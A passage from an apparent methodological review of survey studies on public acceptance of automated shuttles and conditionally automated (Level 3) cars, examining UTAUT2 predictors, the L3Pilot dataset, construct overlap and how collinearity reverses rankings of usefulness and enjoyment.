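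| Study | Respondents | Had they ridden? | Strongest predictor of intention | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Madigan and colleagues, La Rochelle and Lausanne | 349 | Not necessarily | Performance expectancy | 22% |
| Madigan and colleagues, Trikala | 315 | Yes | Hedonic motivation | 59% |
| Nordhoff and colleagues, Trikala reanalysed | The same 315 | Yes | Hedonic motivation | 72% |
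| Nordhoff and colleagues, Berlin | 340 | Yes | Performance expectancy, or compatibility once added | – |
| Rahim and colleagues, Scotland | 1,054 | No | Anxiety | No comparable figure (79.6% classified correctly) |

### Why ease of use adds so little

The usual explanation is that passengers have nothing to operate. Phone users have to learn menus and settings, whereas shuttle passengers get on, sit down and get off, as they would on a bus. Madigan and colleagues give this explanation for Trikala, but also suggest that riders may not have minded some effort because the shuttle was new.

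The explanation fits the Berlin data well. 300 of 336 respondents chose one of the top two of six answers when asked whether learning to use automated shuttles would be easy for them, and only 13 disagreed. A belief that nearly everyone shares cannot explain why some people intend to use the shuttle and others do not, though it could still matter a great deal if it changed. The Berlin scale was also fairly weak, since one of its three items had too low a factor loading to keep.

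In Trikala, by contrast, opinions on ease of use varied about as much as opinions on enjoyment, and ease correlated with intention at 0.59. If the Trikala regression had contained only the three original UTAUT constructs, ease would have had a coefficient of about 0.30, slightly above usefulness (0.28) and social influence (0.27). The coefficient drops to zero only when the model also includes enjoyment and facilitating conditions. Ease had a small effect in the first trials and none in Trikala, but this difference may come from the other variables in the models. The Trikala result is therefore weak evidence that ease doesn't matter to riders.

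The Scottish result is even weaker evidence. The survey measured ease of use with four items on whether respondents could do without a steward for practical help, information, personal safety and faster boarding. Someone may want a steward on a driverless bus late in the evening and still find the bus easy to use.

Passengers in all the shuttle trials also avoided most of the effort of using a real service. They had a steward to help them, and in Trikala they had no fare to pay. Nordhoff and colleagues point out that using a shuttle in regular public transport includes finding it, booking, buying a ticket, boarding and getting a seat, and that the usual questionnaire items are too general to show which of these steps people have in mind. Ease of use could become a strong predictor again if passengers must order the shuttle by app and no one is on board to help a wheelchair user. Madigan and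 colleagues' advice to drop the construct therefore looks premature for any service without an attendant.

### Enjoyment or novelty?

The reason enjoyment predicts intention matters a good deal to an operator. People who enjoy shuttles because the ride is pleasant will probably keep using them, but if they enjoy the novelty of a bus without a driver, the effect should fade as the novelty wears off. The Trikala items covered whether using the shuttle was fun, entertaining and enjoyable, and a passenger could agree with all three for either reason.

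Novelty may help explain why enjoyment had such a strong effect on intention. The average Trikala rider had taken about two trips on a vehicle that few people had seen before. One of the three intention items asked about riding again during the demonstration, so someone who only wanted one more ride could agree with it. In the 2012 phone study, enjoyment had a weaker effect on intention among people with more experience. Madigan and colleagues were not surprised that enjoyment mattered so much for such a new vehicle, and thought that comfort might eventually matter more than novelty.

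In the Trikala data, the correlation between number of rides and enjoyment was 0.02. If the fun wore off quickly, people who had ridden more often should have reported less enjoyment, so this is slight evidence against a novelty effect. The test is rough, though, because very few people had ridden often. Riders who got bored would also have stopped riding, so the frequent riders may be the ones who liked it most. A proper test would require surveying the same people again over several months of regular service.

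*Temporal patterns of user acceptance and recommendation of the automated buses* comes closer to that, with a model of how adopters' and non-adopters' criteria for judging a service change over time. It reports that comfort and convenience most strongly affected satisfaction and perceived usefulness, which in turn raised intention. A service can stay comfortable and convenient after people have stopped being curious about it. The model did not compare these qualities with enjoyment, however, so it supports comfort as a lasting motive without showing that enjoyment fades.

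Enthusiasm for the idea of a driverless shuttle may also be mistaken for enjoyment of the ride. *Exploring the Role of Attitude in the Acceptance of Self-driving Shuttles*, a study of a pilot at the University of California, Davis, found that "liking or enthusiasm" for self-driving shuttles strongly explained acceptance, and that liking and trust reinforced each other. Such enthusiasm can be fragile if it depends on what people imagine the vehicle can do. The shuttle passengers interviewed for Nordhoff's (2020) doctoral thesis, *User Acceptance of Automated Vehicles in Public Transport*, had idealised expectations of the technology, which the media may have shaped.

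If the novelty wears off, intention will have to depend more on usefulness. The Berlin riders agreed strongly that shuttles would be a useful extension of the transport system (5.09 out of 6 on average), but much less that a shuttle would be more useful than the way they already travelled (3.58).

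## What explains the intention to use cars that drive themselves part of the time?

Much the same beliefs explain people's intention to use Level 3 cars and shuttles. Drivers are more likely to say they will use a Level 3 car if they think it would be useful and enjoyable and that people around them would approve. Ease of use and practical support add little. Which belief matters most is much less clear, because the two largest analyses rank usefulness, social influence and enjoyment in opposite order, even though they share respondents and test the same hypotheses.

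### The L3Pilot survey

The L3Pilot project tested Level 3 cars on European roads, and its researchers also surveyed drivers who had never used one. *L3Pilot Global User Acceptance Survey, First Phase Data* (Nordhoff, Beuster and colleagues, 2021) describes the dataset, which contains answers from 18,631 drivers in 17 countries. Drivers in Finland, France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Sweden, the United Kingdom, China and the United States answered between April and June 2019. Those in Spain, Brazil, India, Indonesia, Japan, Russia, South Africa and Turkey answered in March and April 2020.

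Market research companies recruited the respondents by e-mail from online panels, whose members regularly answer surveys. They set quotas for age, gender and income in each country and closed the survey there once the quotas were full. Most respondents received about one euro for the survey, which took roughly 20 minutes. The companies screened out people who almost never drove and those who answered "I don't know" to every question about how a Level 3 car works. Quotas make a sample resemble the population in age, gender and income, but people who join online panels may still be more interested in technology than other drivers.

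Before giving their opinions, respondents read a description of a "conditionally automated car" that steers, accelerates, brakes and overtakes by itself, but only on motorways, in traffic jams, in urban traffic and when parking. The person in the driver's seat could write e-mails or watch videos, but might have to take over at any time, for example at a construction site. The description did not include a price or the number of seconds the driver would get to respond.

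Respondents then answered questions that tested their understanding. They knew most about the car's ability to stay in its lane and least about the limits on where it can operate (Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues, 2022, *Profiling the Enthusiastic, Neutral, and Sceptical Users of Conditionally Automated Cars*). Some may therefore have been rating a car they thought could drive itself almost anywhere.

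### What European drivers expected

In *Using the UTAUT2 model to explain public acceptance of conditionally automated (L3) cars*, Nordhoff, Louw and colleagues (2020) analysed questionnaire answers from 9,118 drivers in eight European countries. The table below paraphrases six of the questionnaire items.

| Statement about a Level 3 car | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be easy to use | 71% | 20% | 9% |
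| I would use it if I had access to one | 60% | 22% | 17% |
| I intend to use one in the future | 44% | 32% | 23% |
| I would use the driving time for other activities | 42% | 27% | 31% |
| People whose opinions I value would prefer that I use one | 35% | 39% | 26% |
| I plan to buy one once it is available | 28% | 33% | 39% |

Support falls from 60% for using a car that is already available to 28% for buying one. The 28% is also a poor forecast of purchases, since respondents did not know the price. Nordhoff and colleagues point out that people who had just bought a car, or could not afford a new one, had reason to disagree with the statement about buying even if they liked the technology.

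The 71% who expected the car to be easy to use had probably not thought much about handovers. The questionnaire items covered ease of learning and use only in general terms, and none mentioned taking back control after reading or watching a film, which is the hard part of using a Level 3 car. In experiments that Nordhoff and colleagues cite, distracted drivers took over less well, and performance depended on the time available and the density of traffic.

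Fewer than half of the drivers wanted to do other things while the car drove itself, although being able to do so is the main advantage of Level 3 over Level 2. Those who did mostly chose things that passengers already do, such as talking to fellow travellers (45%), using the internet or watching videos (44%) and looking at the landscape (42%). Only 17% of them wanted to work.

### Two analyses of the survey, two rankings

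The questionnaire had 24 items for intention and five predictors. Like most vehicle studies, it left out habit and price value. After a factor analysis, Nordhoff and colleagues kept only two items for each construct, which narrowed some of the constructs, as similar deletions had in Trikala. Performance expectancy now measured only whether respondents expected the car to make journeys safer and more comfortable, because the team had dropped the item on using driving time for other activities, the benefit specific to Level 3. The intention measure combined intending to use such a car with planning to buy one.

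The team then estimated a covariance-based structural equation model. Hedonic motivation had the largest direct path to intention (0.496), followed by social influence (0.393) and performance expectancy (0.107). The paths from effort expectancy (0.082) and facilitating conditions (−0.095) were not statistically significant. Together, the constructs explained 87.7% of the variance in intention.

The structural equation model explains 88% of the variation in drivers' intention, far more than the 59% that regression explained in Trikala, but much of the gap comes from the method. The model corrects for measurement error. Without that correction, an ordinary regression on the drivers' average scores, calculated from the published correlations, would explain only about 66%. The 66% gives a better idea of how well one could guess a driver's stated intention from their other answers.

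In *Global drivers and barriers to the public acceptance of autonomous vehicles*, Saravanos (2026) tested the same hypotheses on all 17 countries. The sample of 18,603 drivers leaves out 28 people who gave their gender as "other", a group too small to analyse separately. About half the drivers in the sample are the Europeans from the earlier analysis. Saravanos used partial least squares and dropped only one of the 24 items, which was about using the driving time for other activities.

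In this analysis, performance expectancy had the largest direct path (0.382), followed by social influence (0.331) and hedonic motivation (0.185). The paths from effort expectancy (0.054) and facilitating conditions (0.028) were statistically significant, but so small that only a very large sample could detect them. The model explained 82.7% of the variance in intention.

The European drivers therefore seem to care most about enjoyment and the global sample most about usefulness, with social influence second in both. The analyses do not show that Europeans want Level 3 cars for pleasure and other people want them for practical reasons. Saravanos fitted one model to all the countries together and did not compare regions. The two analyses also used different items and methods, which can change the relative weights of constructs that overlap this heavily. de Winter and Nordhoff, who worked with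 the same dataset, raise the possibility that the answers mainly reflect how positive a person is about the technology in general.

Pooling countries may also raise the variance explained. Nordhoff and colleagues grouped drivers by their average answer to two intention items and found 42% enthusiasts, 42% neutrals and 16% sceptics across the 17 countries. The share of enthusiasts was 84% in India and 13% in Finland. If Indian drivers also rate the car as more useful and more enjoyable than Finnish drivers, beliefs and intention will correlate in the pooled data even if they are unrelated within each country. Neither analysis separates differences between countries from differences between individuals.

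### Surveys with other respondents

For *Gauging Public Acceptance of Conditionally Automated Vehicles in the United States* (2024), Saravanos, Pissadaki and colleagues gave 358 Americans an information sheet on Level 3 cars and an adapted version of the L3Pilot questionnaire. Social influence had the largest direct path coefficient to intention (0.566), followed by performance expectancy (0.255). Hedonic motivation, the strongest predictor in the European analysis, had a coefficient of −0.008. The model explained 88.1% of the variance in intention.

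The American respondents were also much keener than the Europeans. Among the Americans, 87% expected the car to be easy to use and 69% planned to buy one. These figures are a poor guide to American drivers in general, since about 85% of the sample had at least a bachelor's degree and 88% worked full-time. Saravanos and colleagues suggest that Americans may rely more on their peers' opinions, while Europeans may care more about personal satisfaction. But with 358 people, the margin of error on the enjoyment path is about 0.2 either way. The results could easily come from the sample or the overlap between constructs rather than national culture.

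A newer study by Nordhoff, Calvert and colleagues, *User Acceptance of AI in Transport*, published online in October 2025, used a different questionnaire, which 9,339 drivers in nine countries answered in February 2021. They left out ease of use and added trust and "teaming", which covered drivers' willingness to monitor the car and respond to its requests. Performance expectancy had the largest path coefficient (0.360), followed by social influence (0.297), trust (0.245) and teaming (−0.084). Enjoyment had little effect (0.058).

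The constructs in this study share names with those in the L3Pilot analyses but differ in content. The study measured enjoyment with one item and social influence with two, one on whether a Level 3 car would bring status and prestige and the other on whether the respondent would be proud to own one. Someone who would be proud to own the car probably also expects to enjoy it, so the estimated effect of social influence may include part of the effect of enjoyment.

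The study also asked a more realistic question about buying. 31% agreed that their next car would be a Level 3 car if one was available, and 40% disagreed. The 31% is close to the 28% in the European sample, although only four of the nine countries were the same. About 71% wanted to stay engaged in driving, for example by touching the steering wheel from time to time, so that they could respond to the car. Many drivers apparently want to use a Level 3 car much as they would use a Level 2 car.

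| Direct path to intention | Eight European countries | 17 countries | United States | Nine countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 9,118 | 18,603 | 358 | 9,339 |
| Performance expectancy | 0.107 | 0.382 | 0.255 | 0.360 |
| Social influence | 0.393 | 0.331 | 0.566 | 0.297 |
| Hedonic motivation | 0.496 | 0.185 | −0.008 (n.s.) | 0.058 |
| Effort expectancy | 0.082 (n.s.) | 0.054 | 0.121 (n.s.) | Not in the model |
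| Facilitating conditions | −0.095 (n.s.) | 0.028 | 0.011 (n.s.) | 0.031 |
| Variance explained | 88% | 83% | 88% | – |

*n.s. = not statistically significant*

Social influence has a sizeable effect on intention in all four analyses, whereas the effect of enjoyment ranges from nothing to the largest of all. Ease of use consistently has a weak effect. Nordhoff and colleagues list several smaller studies of Level 3 cars in which it did predict intention, but those studies used the Technology Acceptance Model, which lacks separate constructs for enjoyment and facilitating conditions. In Trikala, too, ease of use had an effect only when the model left out those two constructs.

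Research on fully automated cars does not settle the order of importance either. According to Saravanos and colleagues, a 2023 study of autonomous vehicles by Foroughi and colleagues found that trust, enjoyment, social influence, compatibility and ease of use all affected the intention to use them.

### From direct to total effects

The paths in the table are direct effects, but the L3Pilot analyses also include arrows between the beliefs. In the 17-country model, enjoyment has arrows to usefulness and ease of use as well as to intention. Its total effect is the sum of three parts:

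0.185 + (0.389 × 0.382) + (0.194 × 0.097) ≈ 0.352

Enjoyment affects intention directly and through two indirect routes. The route through usefulness adds nearly 0.15, which is the path from enjoyment to usefulness (0.389) multiplied by the path from usefulness to intention (0.382). The route through ease of use adds about 0.02, which is the path from enjoyment to ease of use (0.194) multiplied by the total effect of ease of use on intention (0.097). That total combines a direct effect (0.054) with an effect through usefulness (0.112 × 0.382). Counting the indirect routes nearly doubles the effect of enjoyment and brings it close to that of usefulness, which affects intention only directly (0.382).

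The same calculation for social influence gives a much larger number:

| Route from social influence to intention | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | | 0.331 |
| Through enjoyment | 0.519 × 0.352 | 0.183 |
| Through facilitating conditions | 0.653 × 0.277 | 0.181 |
| Through usefulness | 0.307 × 0.382 | 0.117 |
| Through ease of use | 0.127 × 0.097 | 0.012 |
| Total | | 0.824 |

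The total matches the 0.825 that Saravanos reports, to within rounding. It is so large because the model, like the Trikala reanalysis, puts social influence at the start of the causal chain, so any variation it shares with the other beliefs counts as an effect of social influence.

A construct placed first in the model has a total effect on intention practically equal to its simple correlation with intention. The published paths imply correlations with intention of about 0.85 for usefulness, 0.82 for social influence and 0.81 for enjoyment. If Saravanos had put usefulness first, its total effect would have been about 0.85, the strongest of any construct. That model would have fit the data equally well, because the original has an arrow between every pair of beliefs, and any other ordering that connects every pair reproduces the same correlations.

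Social influence may not come first. In 2019, hardly any respondents can have known someone with a Level 3 car, and 39% of the Europeans were neutral about whether people whose opinions they valued would want them to use one. As in Trikala, the causation may run the other way. In the 17-country analysis, the social influence scale also includes an item on whether respondents would recommend such a car to others, which measures their own opinion. The European analysis left that item out, but its paths still imply a total effect of about 0.87 for social influence, so the item alone does not explain its size.

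Both L3Pilot analyses assume that expecting to enjoy the car makes people see it as more useful. In the nine-country study, Nordhoff and colleagues assumed the reverse, on the theory that people first judge a technology's benefits and then develop feelings about it. They estimated a path of 0.852 from usefulness to enjoyment. In their model, enjoyment has no indirect effect on intention, so its total effect equals its direct effect, 0.058.

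These models imply different strategies for a manufacturer. If enjoyment makes a car seem useful, a pleasant test drive could persuade people of its benefits, but if seeing the car as useful makes people expect to enjoy it, the manufacturer should demonstrate the benefits. An experiment could show which is right, for example by giving evidence of the benefits to some drivers, chosen at random, and then asking all the drivers how much they would enjoy the car.

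### Age, gender and driver assistance

Age, gender and experience with driver assistance explain very little once the beliefs are in the model. In the European analysis, adding all of them raised the variance explained from 87.7% to 88.3%. Age had the largest coefficient of these (−0.082). Experience with six of the nine assistance systems in the questionnaire had no significant effect. Drivers who used adaptive cruise control or self-parking were slightly more likely to intend to use a Level 3 car, and drivers who used parking sensors or cameras were slightly less likely. In the 17-country analysis, the coefficients were −0.023 for age, −0.030 for being a woman and 0.028 for the number of assistance systems a driver had used.

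As in Trikala, older and younger drivers can differ in keenness even when the coefficients are small. In a direct comparison, Nordhoff and colleagues found modest differences between sceptics and enthusiasts. Among sceptics, 67% were aged 36 to 69, compared with 57% of enthusiasts. Men made up 55% of enthusiasts, but in China, India and Turkey women were more likely than men to be enthusiasts.

Age, gender and experience also barely change how strongly each belief predicts intention. They greatly improved the 2012 phone model, but none had a significant moderating effect in the European analysis. Saravanos, with twice as many drivers, found that age changed four of the five links between beliefs and intention, but by no more than 0.027. The path coefficient from enjoyment to intention, for example, is 0.185 on average and about 0.21 for someone one standard deviation older. In the phone study,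 by contrast, enjoyment mattered most to younger men.

The American study found that enjoyment mattered more to men than to women, probably by chance. Saravanos and colleagues tested 55 moderating effects, of which two or three should look significant by chance alone, and only this one did. The 17-country analysis, with about fifty times as many respondents, found no such difference.

The L3Pilot respondents also had no experience with a Level 3 car, and experience with parking sensors or cruise control is a poor substitute. Their answers therefore cannot show whether enjoyment would come to matter less to owners, as it did to phone users.

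## Do the constructs measure different things, or one general attitude?

Drivers in the L3Pilot survey gave such similar answers about usefulness, enjoyment and intention that these questions may not measure separate beliefs. If they do not, the path coefficients are a poor guide to why people want a Level 3 car. The evidence suggests that respondents distinguished whether the car appealed to them from whether they could handle it, but they hardly distinguished usefulness from enjoyment.

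### One factor behind 41 items

The strongest case for a single attitude comes from *Acceptance of conditionally automated cars* (de Winter and Nordhoff, 2022). It analyses 18,590 respondents' answers to 41 L3Pilot items covering the UTAUT2 constructs, safety, trust and data privacy. The paper uses principal component analysis, a close relative of factor analysis. This method finds the weighted average of the items that captures the most variance in the answers, then another average uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

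If the 41 answers were unrelated, each of these averages would capture about 2.4% of the variance (1/41). In the L3Pilot data, one captured 54.6%, and no other captured more than 4.0%. De Winter and Nordhoff call that average the general acceptance factor.

All 41 items loaded on this factor, with loadings from 0.55 to 0.83. The items on intending to use the car, finding it useful in daily life, finding it enjoyable and being willing to recommend it all loaded at 0.83, although the questionnaire assigns them to four different constructs. An item on letting the car monitor the driver's eyes for drowsiness had the lowest loading. A respondent's score on the factor is therefore close to their average agreement with all 41 statements.

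De Winter and Nordhoff also extracted six factors, which they found easy to interpret. These factors match the UTAUT2 constructs only loosely:

- Social influence was the only one of the five UTAUT2 predictors with a factor to itself.
- Ease of use and facilitating conditions shared a factor.
- Enjoyment shared a factor with the two items on everyday usefulness and one on intention.
- The remaining factors covered safety and trust, data privacy, and using the car for particular trips such as commuting or holidays.

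Correlations between scores on the six factors ranged from 0.54 to 0.82. Thirteen of the 41 items did not load above 0.50 on any factor. These included all four items that the European analysis had used to measure usefulness and intention: reaching one's destination more safely, reaching it more comfortably, intending to use the car, and planning to buy one.

### Six beliefs can look like one

A dominant first factor can appear even when people hold more than one attitude. Suppose a questionnaire measures six beliefs with seven items each, and items correlate at 0.67 within a belief and 0.51 across beliefs. Dividing 0.51 by 0.67 corrects for measurement error and gives a correlation of 0.76 between any two beliefs. The two overlap a good deal, but 42% of the variance in each is not shared with the other.

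In this invented questionnaire, the first factor would capture 54.5% of the variance, and the next five would capture 3.5% each. The first factor's share is almost exactly the 54.6% found in L3Pilot, even though the invented answers come from six beliefs. The L3Pilot figure shows that the items correlate strongly on average, at about 0.53, but either one attitude or several related ones could have produced that correlation.

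The size of the general factor also depends on the questionnaire. De Winter and Nordhoff cite a 2018 survey in which 7,755 people rated 58 statements about driverless vehicles. The first factor captured only 19.6% of the variance, which implies an average correlation of about 0.18 between items.

The choice of items also raised the L3Pilot figure. De Winter and Nordhoff left out four items about concerns, such as worrying that a malfunction might cause an accident, because those items correlated only weakly with the rest. If the four items had not correlated with the rest at all, including them would have lowered the first factor's share to about 50%.

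De Winter and Nordhoff also argue for the general factor because it relates to age in the same way in all 17 countries. In their fitted curve, scores rise slightly among young adults, peak at about age 30, and then fall. This shows that the score reflects something systematic, but not that one score is better than several. Three of the six separate factors also declined with age, and age groups may differ in how they tend to answer questionnaires.

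Acceptance research has been compared with research on intelligence, where the psychologist Frank Schmidt argued that specific abilities predict nothing once general ability is held constant. Testing that claim requires an outcome measured separately from the test, such as performance at work. The L3Pilot survey has no such outcome, since respondents stated their intention in the same questionnaire as their beliefs.

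### Response style, real attitude or an unfamiliar car

De Winter and Nordhoff consider several explanations for the general factor. People may be more or less positive about automated cars overall and answer every question accordingly. Some may tend to agree with any statement in a questionnaire. People who have never used a Level 3 car may also be unable to distinguish its ease of use from its usefulness.

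To test for response habits, they compared people who finished the questionnaire in under 10 minutes with people who took more than 20 (the median was about 14). If some people rush through ticking "agree" and others rush through ticking "disagree", every item will correlate with every other, whatever the items are about. The first factor captured 60.0% of the variance among the fast respondents and 48.6% among the slow ones, so careless or habitual answering probably accounts for part of that factor.

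Even among the slow respondents, the average correlation between items was about 0.47, compared with 0.59 among the fast ones. Slowness is an imperfect sign of care, because some people may have left the questionnaire open while doing something else. De Winter and Nordhoff also suggest that a tendency to tick "agree" may itself be a trait that resembles acceptance.

De Winter and Nordhoff found weak correlations for the omitted items on concerns. If people answered only from a general attitude, those who liked the car should have disagreed that it worried them, which would produce strong negative correlations. If they agreed with everything out of habit, the correlations would be positive. A mixture of the two could produce weak correlations. Alternatively, many drivers may want the car and also worry about it, which a single scale from negative to positive would miss. De Winter and Nordhoff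 suspect an effect of negative wording, but the data do not rule out separate concerns.

Their third explanation implies that constructs should overlap less once people know the vehicle. The Trikala riders' answers partly fit this. Even after correction for measurement error, no two of their five beliefs correlate above 0.9, whereas some pairs in the L3Pilot data do. But Madigan and colleagues had deleted items that made the constructs harder to tell apart, and shuttles differ from cars, so this comparison is only suggestive.

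### How much can similar wording explain?

Survey answers can also correlate because the items mean similar things. Arnulf, Larsen and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Survey Responses*, point out that anyone who agrees that today is Monday will also agree that tomorrow is Tuesday, so we learn nothing about the person from the correlation between the two answers. They suspected that much survey research on leadership and motivation finds relationships of this kind.

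To test this, they used language-processing algorithms to rate how similar in meaning each pair of survey items was, and compared the ratings with the correlations between people's answers. In a leadership survey of 1,649 people at a financial company, the ratings explained 79% of the variance in the correlations among 990 pairs of items. In two other workplace surveys, they explained 53% and 47%.

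These percentages slightly overstate how well the algorithms did, because the programs could not tell a statement from its opposite and the researchers used theory to decide which correlations should be negative. In a personality test, whose items sample a wide range of behaviour, similarity explained only 0.4%.

The leadership survey's separate scales showed an acceptable fit in a conventional factor analysis, even though similarity of meaning predicted most of the correlations. Arnulf and colleagues conclude that factor analysis does not detect the influence of wording. A good fit in a vehicle study therefore does not rule out that influence either.

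Gefen and Larsen (2017), in *Controlling for Lexical Closeness in Survey Research*, applied a similar method to the Technology Acceptance Model. They calculated how closely the words in the model's items are related in two large collections of press articles, one from business publications and one from general newspapers, without surveying anyone. After they removed a few ambiguous items, the rest fell into the expected groups for usefulness, ease of use and intended use. Usefulness and ease of use "explained" 53% of the variance in intended use in both collections.

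The same study also provides good evidence that wording doesn't explain everything. When Gefen and Larsen used items from a 2003 online shopping survey, the press articles again reproduced the groups and the link between ease of use and usefulness. But in the article-based results, usefulness and ease of use explained at most 2% of the variance in intention, compared with 67% in the survey respondents' answers. How much wording contributes to an apparent effect on intention evidently depends on how the intention items are phrased.

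More recent language models predict answers better than these early programs did. According to *semanticfa* (Yanitski and Westbury, 2026), a preregistered study by Hommel and Arslan used item wording to predict the correlations between whole psychological scales and between single items. The predictions correlated with the observed values at 0.84 for scales and 0.59 for items. *Evaluating cross-encoders* states that wording may partly explain the correlations researchers use to judge whether scales measure the same thing.

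Yanitski and Westbury also describe a 2026 study by Kojima and colleagues of 145 psychiatric symptom items. A general factor derived from the items' wording alone had a congruence of 0.97 with the one in people's answers, where 1 means that two factors have the same pattern of loadings. This is limited evidence that the general factor comes from the wording, because congruence tends to be high when all the loadings are positive and similar in size. For example, the 41 L3Pilot loadings would have a congruence of 0.99 with an invented factor on which every item loaded equally. Language models also tend to rate even unrelated sentences as somewhat similar, which by itself creates a general factor.

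None of these studies used a vehicle questionnaire, but the same problem may affect the L3Pilot items. The three enjoyment items and the two usefulness items in the European analysis all begin "Using a conditionally automated car would". One of the usefulness items concerns comfort, which Nordhoff and colleagues acknowledge is close in meaning to enjoyment. They suggest respondents may have found usefulness and enjoyment hard to tell apart.

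### Testing whether two constructs differ

Discriminant validity is evidence that two constructs measure different things. Nordhoff and colleagues tested for this by checking whether each construct was more closely related to its own items than to any other construct. Usefulness and enjoyment seemed to pass, since their scores correlated at 0.75, below the corresponding figures of 0.84 and 0.82 for their own items.

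The comparison is too lenient, however, because the 0.75 is a correlation between scores that contain measurement error, whereas the 0.84 and 0.82 describe constructs without it. The two scales have reliabilities (alphas) of 0.82 and 0.80, so the corrected correlation is:

0.75 / √(0.82 × 0.80) ≈ 0.93

The paths in the published structural model imply the same correlation of 0.93 between usefulness and enjoyment, so the two fail the test. Ease of use and facilitating conditions also fail, with a correlation of 0.95 after correction.

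Saravanos used a newer test, the heterotrait–monotrait ratio (HTMT), which divides the average correlation between items of different constructs by the average correlation between items of the same construct. In the invented questionnaire above, the ratio was 0.76. A ratio of 1 would mean that the items do not distinguish the two constructs at all, and researchers commonly treat anything above 0.90 as too much overlap. In the 17-country data, five pairs of constructs exceeded 0.90.

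The table compares these ratios with the corrected correlations from the European data. The European column and the last two values in the 17-country column are calculated from published results.

| Pair of constructs | Eight European countries | 17 countries |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and intention | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| Social influence and intention | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| Ease of use and facilitating conditions | 0.95 | 0.94 |
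| Enjoyment and intention | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Usefulness and enjoyment | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Social influence and facilitating conditions | 0.55 | 0.78 |
| Social influence and ease of use | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Saravanos notes that all five high ratios are still reliably below 1 and that every item loads most strongly on its own construct. But with 18,603 respondents, the margins of error are so small that even a ratio of 0.99 could count as reliably below 1. For usefulness and intention, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.962 to 0.971. Willingness to recommend the car loads only slightly more strongly on its own construct, social influence (0.83), than on intention (0.77).

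The table is evidence against both a single general attitude and the full set of separate constructs. Ease of use and facilitating conditions are nearly the same, as expected, since both sets of items ask whether respondents could learn to use the car. Both are clearly distinct from social influence. Usefulness and enjoyment are also close to each other, and both are nearly indistinguishable from intention.

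Because the constructs also overlap with intention, the 83% of its variance that the 17-country model explains partly reflects how consistently people answer similar questions. Someone who agrees that the car would be "useful in my daily life" has almost answered whether they would use it for everyday trips.

### Why the ranking reversed

When two predictors overlap, regression has little information to separate their effects. The variance inflation factor measures how much less certain each coefficient becomes. With two predictors, it is 1 / (1 − r²), where r is their correlation. The uncorrected correlation of 0.75 gives a factor of 2.3, in line with the values below 3 that Nordhoff and colleagues reported. The corrected correlation of 0.93 gives about 7, which makes the margin of error on each coefficient about 2.6 times as wide as it would be if the predictors were unrelated.

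Collinearity is worse in the full model. In the European analysis, the other four beliefs explain 87.9% of the variance in usefulness, which implies a variance inflation factor of about 8.

A sample of 9,118 can absorb much of this loss of precision, since dividing it by seven still leaves the equivalent of about 1,300 people. Chance is therefore not the main problem. Coefficients of overlapping predictors are also extremely sensitive to small systematic changes in the correlations, which a larger sample does not remove. With two predictors, the coefficient of the first is:

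β₁ = (r₁ − r₂ × r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

r₁ and r₂ are the correlations of the two predictors with intention, and r₁₂ is their correlation with each other. In the table, r₁₂ stays at 0.93 while r₁ and r₂ vary slightly. The second row uses the corrected European values.

| Usefulness with intention (r) | Enjoyment with intention (r) | Coefficient for usefulness | Coefficient for enjoyment | Variance explained |
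|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.03 | 0.89 | 85% |
| 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 82% |
| 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 82% |
| 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 82% |
| 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.03 | 85% |

Between the second and fourth rows, each belief's correlation with intention changes by only 0.02, but enjoyment's coefficient goes from nearly twice that of usefulness to about half of it. The variance explained stays the same. If the two beliefs correlated at only 0.40, the same change would move each coefficient by about 0.03 instead of 0.28.

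De Winter and Nordhoff show a similar problem in real data. Safety and trust, ease of use, and enjoyment all correlated negatively with age (−0.19, −0.12 and −0.21). A regression predicting age from all three gave coefficients of −0.07, 0.09 and −0.23. The coefficient for ease of use was positive, although older people tended to expect the car to be harder to use.

The reversal between the two L3Pilot analyses probably has the same cause. Usefulness and enjoyment overlap almost equally in both (0.93 and 0.92), but the correlation between usefulness and intention is 0.88 in the European data and 0.97 in the 17-country data. Putting the 17-country ratios into the formula gives coefficients of 0.77 for usefulness and 0.21 for enjoyment. For Europe, enjoyment has the larger coefficient, at 0.60 compared with 0.32 for usefulness.

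### Which items each analysis kept

The two research teams measured the constructs with different items, which may be enough to explain that change. The table shows which items each team kept.

| Construct | Items in both analyses | Added in the 17-country analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Performance expectancy | Travel more safely; travel more comfortably | Useful in daily life; useful for daily mobility needs |
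| Effort expectancy | Easy to learn; easy to use | Easy to become skilful |
| Social influence | People whose opinions I value; people who influence my behaviour | People important to me; I would recommend it |
| Facilitating conditions | Could acquire the knowledge; would have the knowledge | Compatible with my devices; could get help |
| Hedonic motivation | Fun; enjoyable | Entertaining |
| Behavioural intention | Intend to use; plan to buy | Would use if I had access; would use on everyday trips; would use in bad weather or darkness |

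The 17-country analysis added items about daily life to its measure of usefulness and an item about everyday trips to its measure of intention. These items are very similar, so the correlation between usefulness and intention should rise.

Nordhoff and colleagues dropped items partly because they correlated too highly with other constructs. This made the constructs easier to separate, but it also removed the most direct questions about whether the car would be useful.

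The countries and statistical methods also differed, so the items may not account for the whole reversal. Fitting the model with both sets of items to data from the same drivers would show how much the choice of items matters. The L3Pilot data are public, and de Winter and Nordhoff (2022) published their analysis script in *Supplementary data for the paper 'Acceptance of conditionally automated cars'*, so other researchers could run this comparison without another survey.

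The two analyses give similar estimates of the combined effect of usefulness and enjoyment but divide it differently. The two direct paths add up to 0.60 in the European analysis (0.107 for usefulness + 0.496 for enjoyment) and 0.57 in the 17-country analysis (0.382 + 0.185). The invented rows in the earlier table show the same pattern, each with a sum of 0.92. A manufacturer can conclude from both analyses that drivers who find the car appealing are more likely to intend to use it, but neither is a sound basis for choosing between an advertisement about fun and one about usefulness.

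### Do separate constructs predict better?

One reason to keep the constructs separate would be that they help predict new people's answers. Saravanos tested this by repeatedly fitting the 17-country model to nine tenths of the drivers and predicting the answers of the remaining tenth. The predictions covered 19 items, all those in the model except the social influence items.

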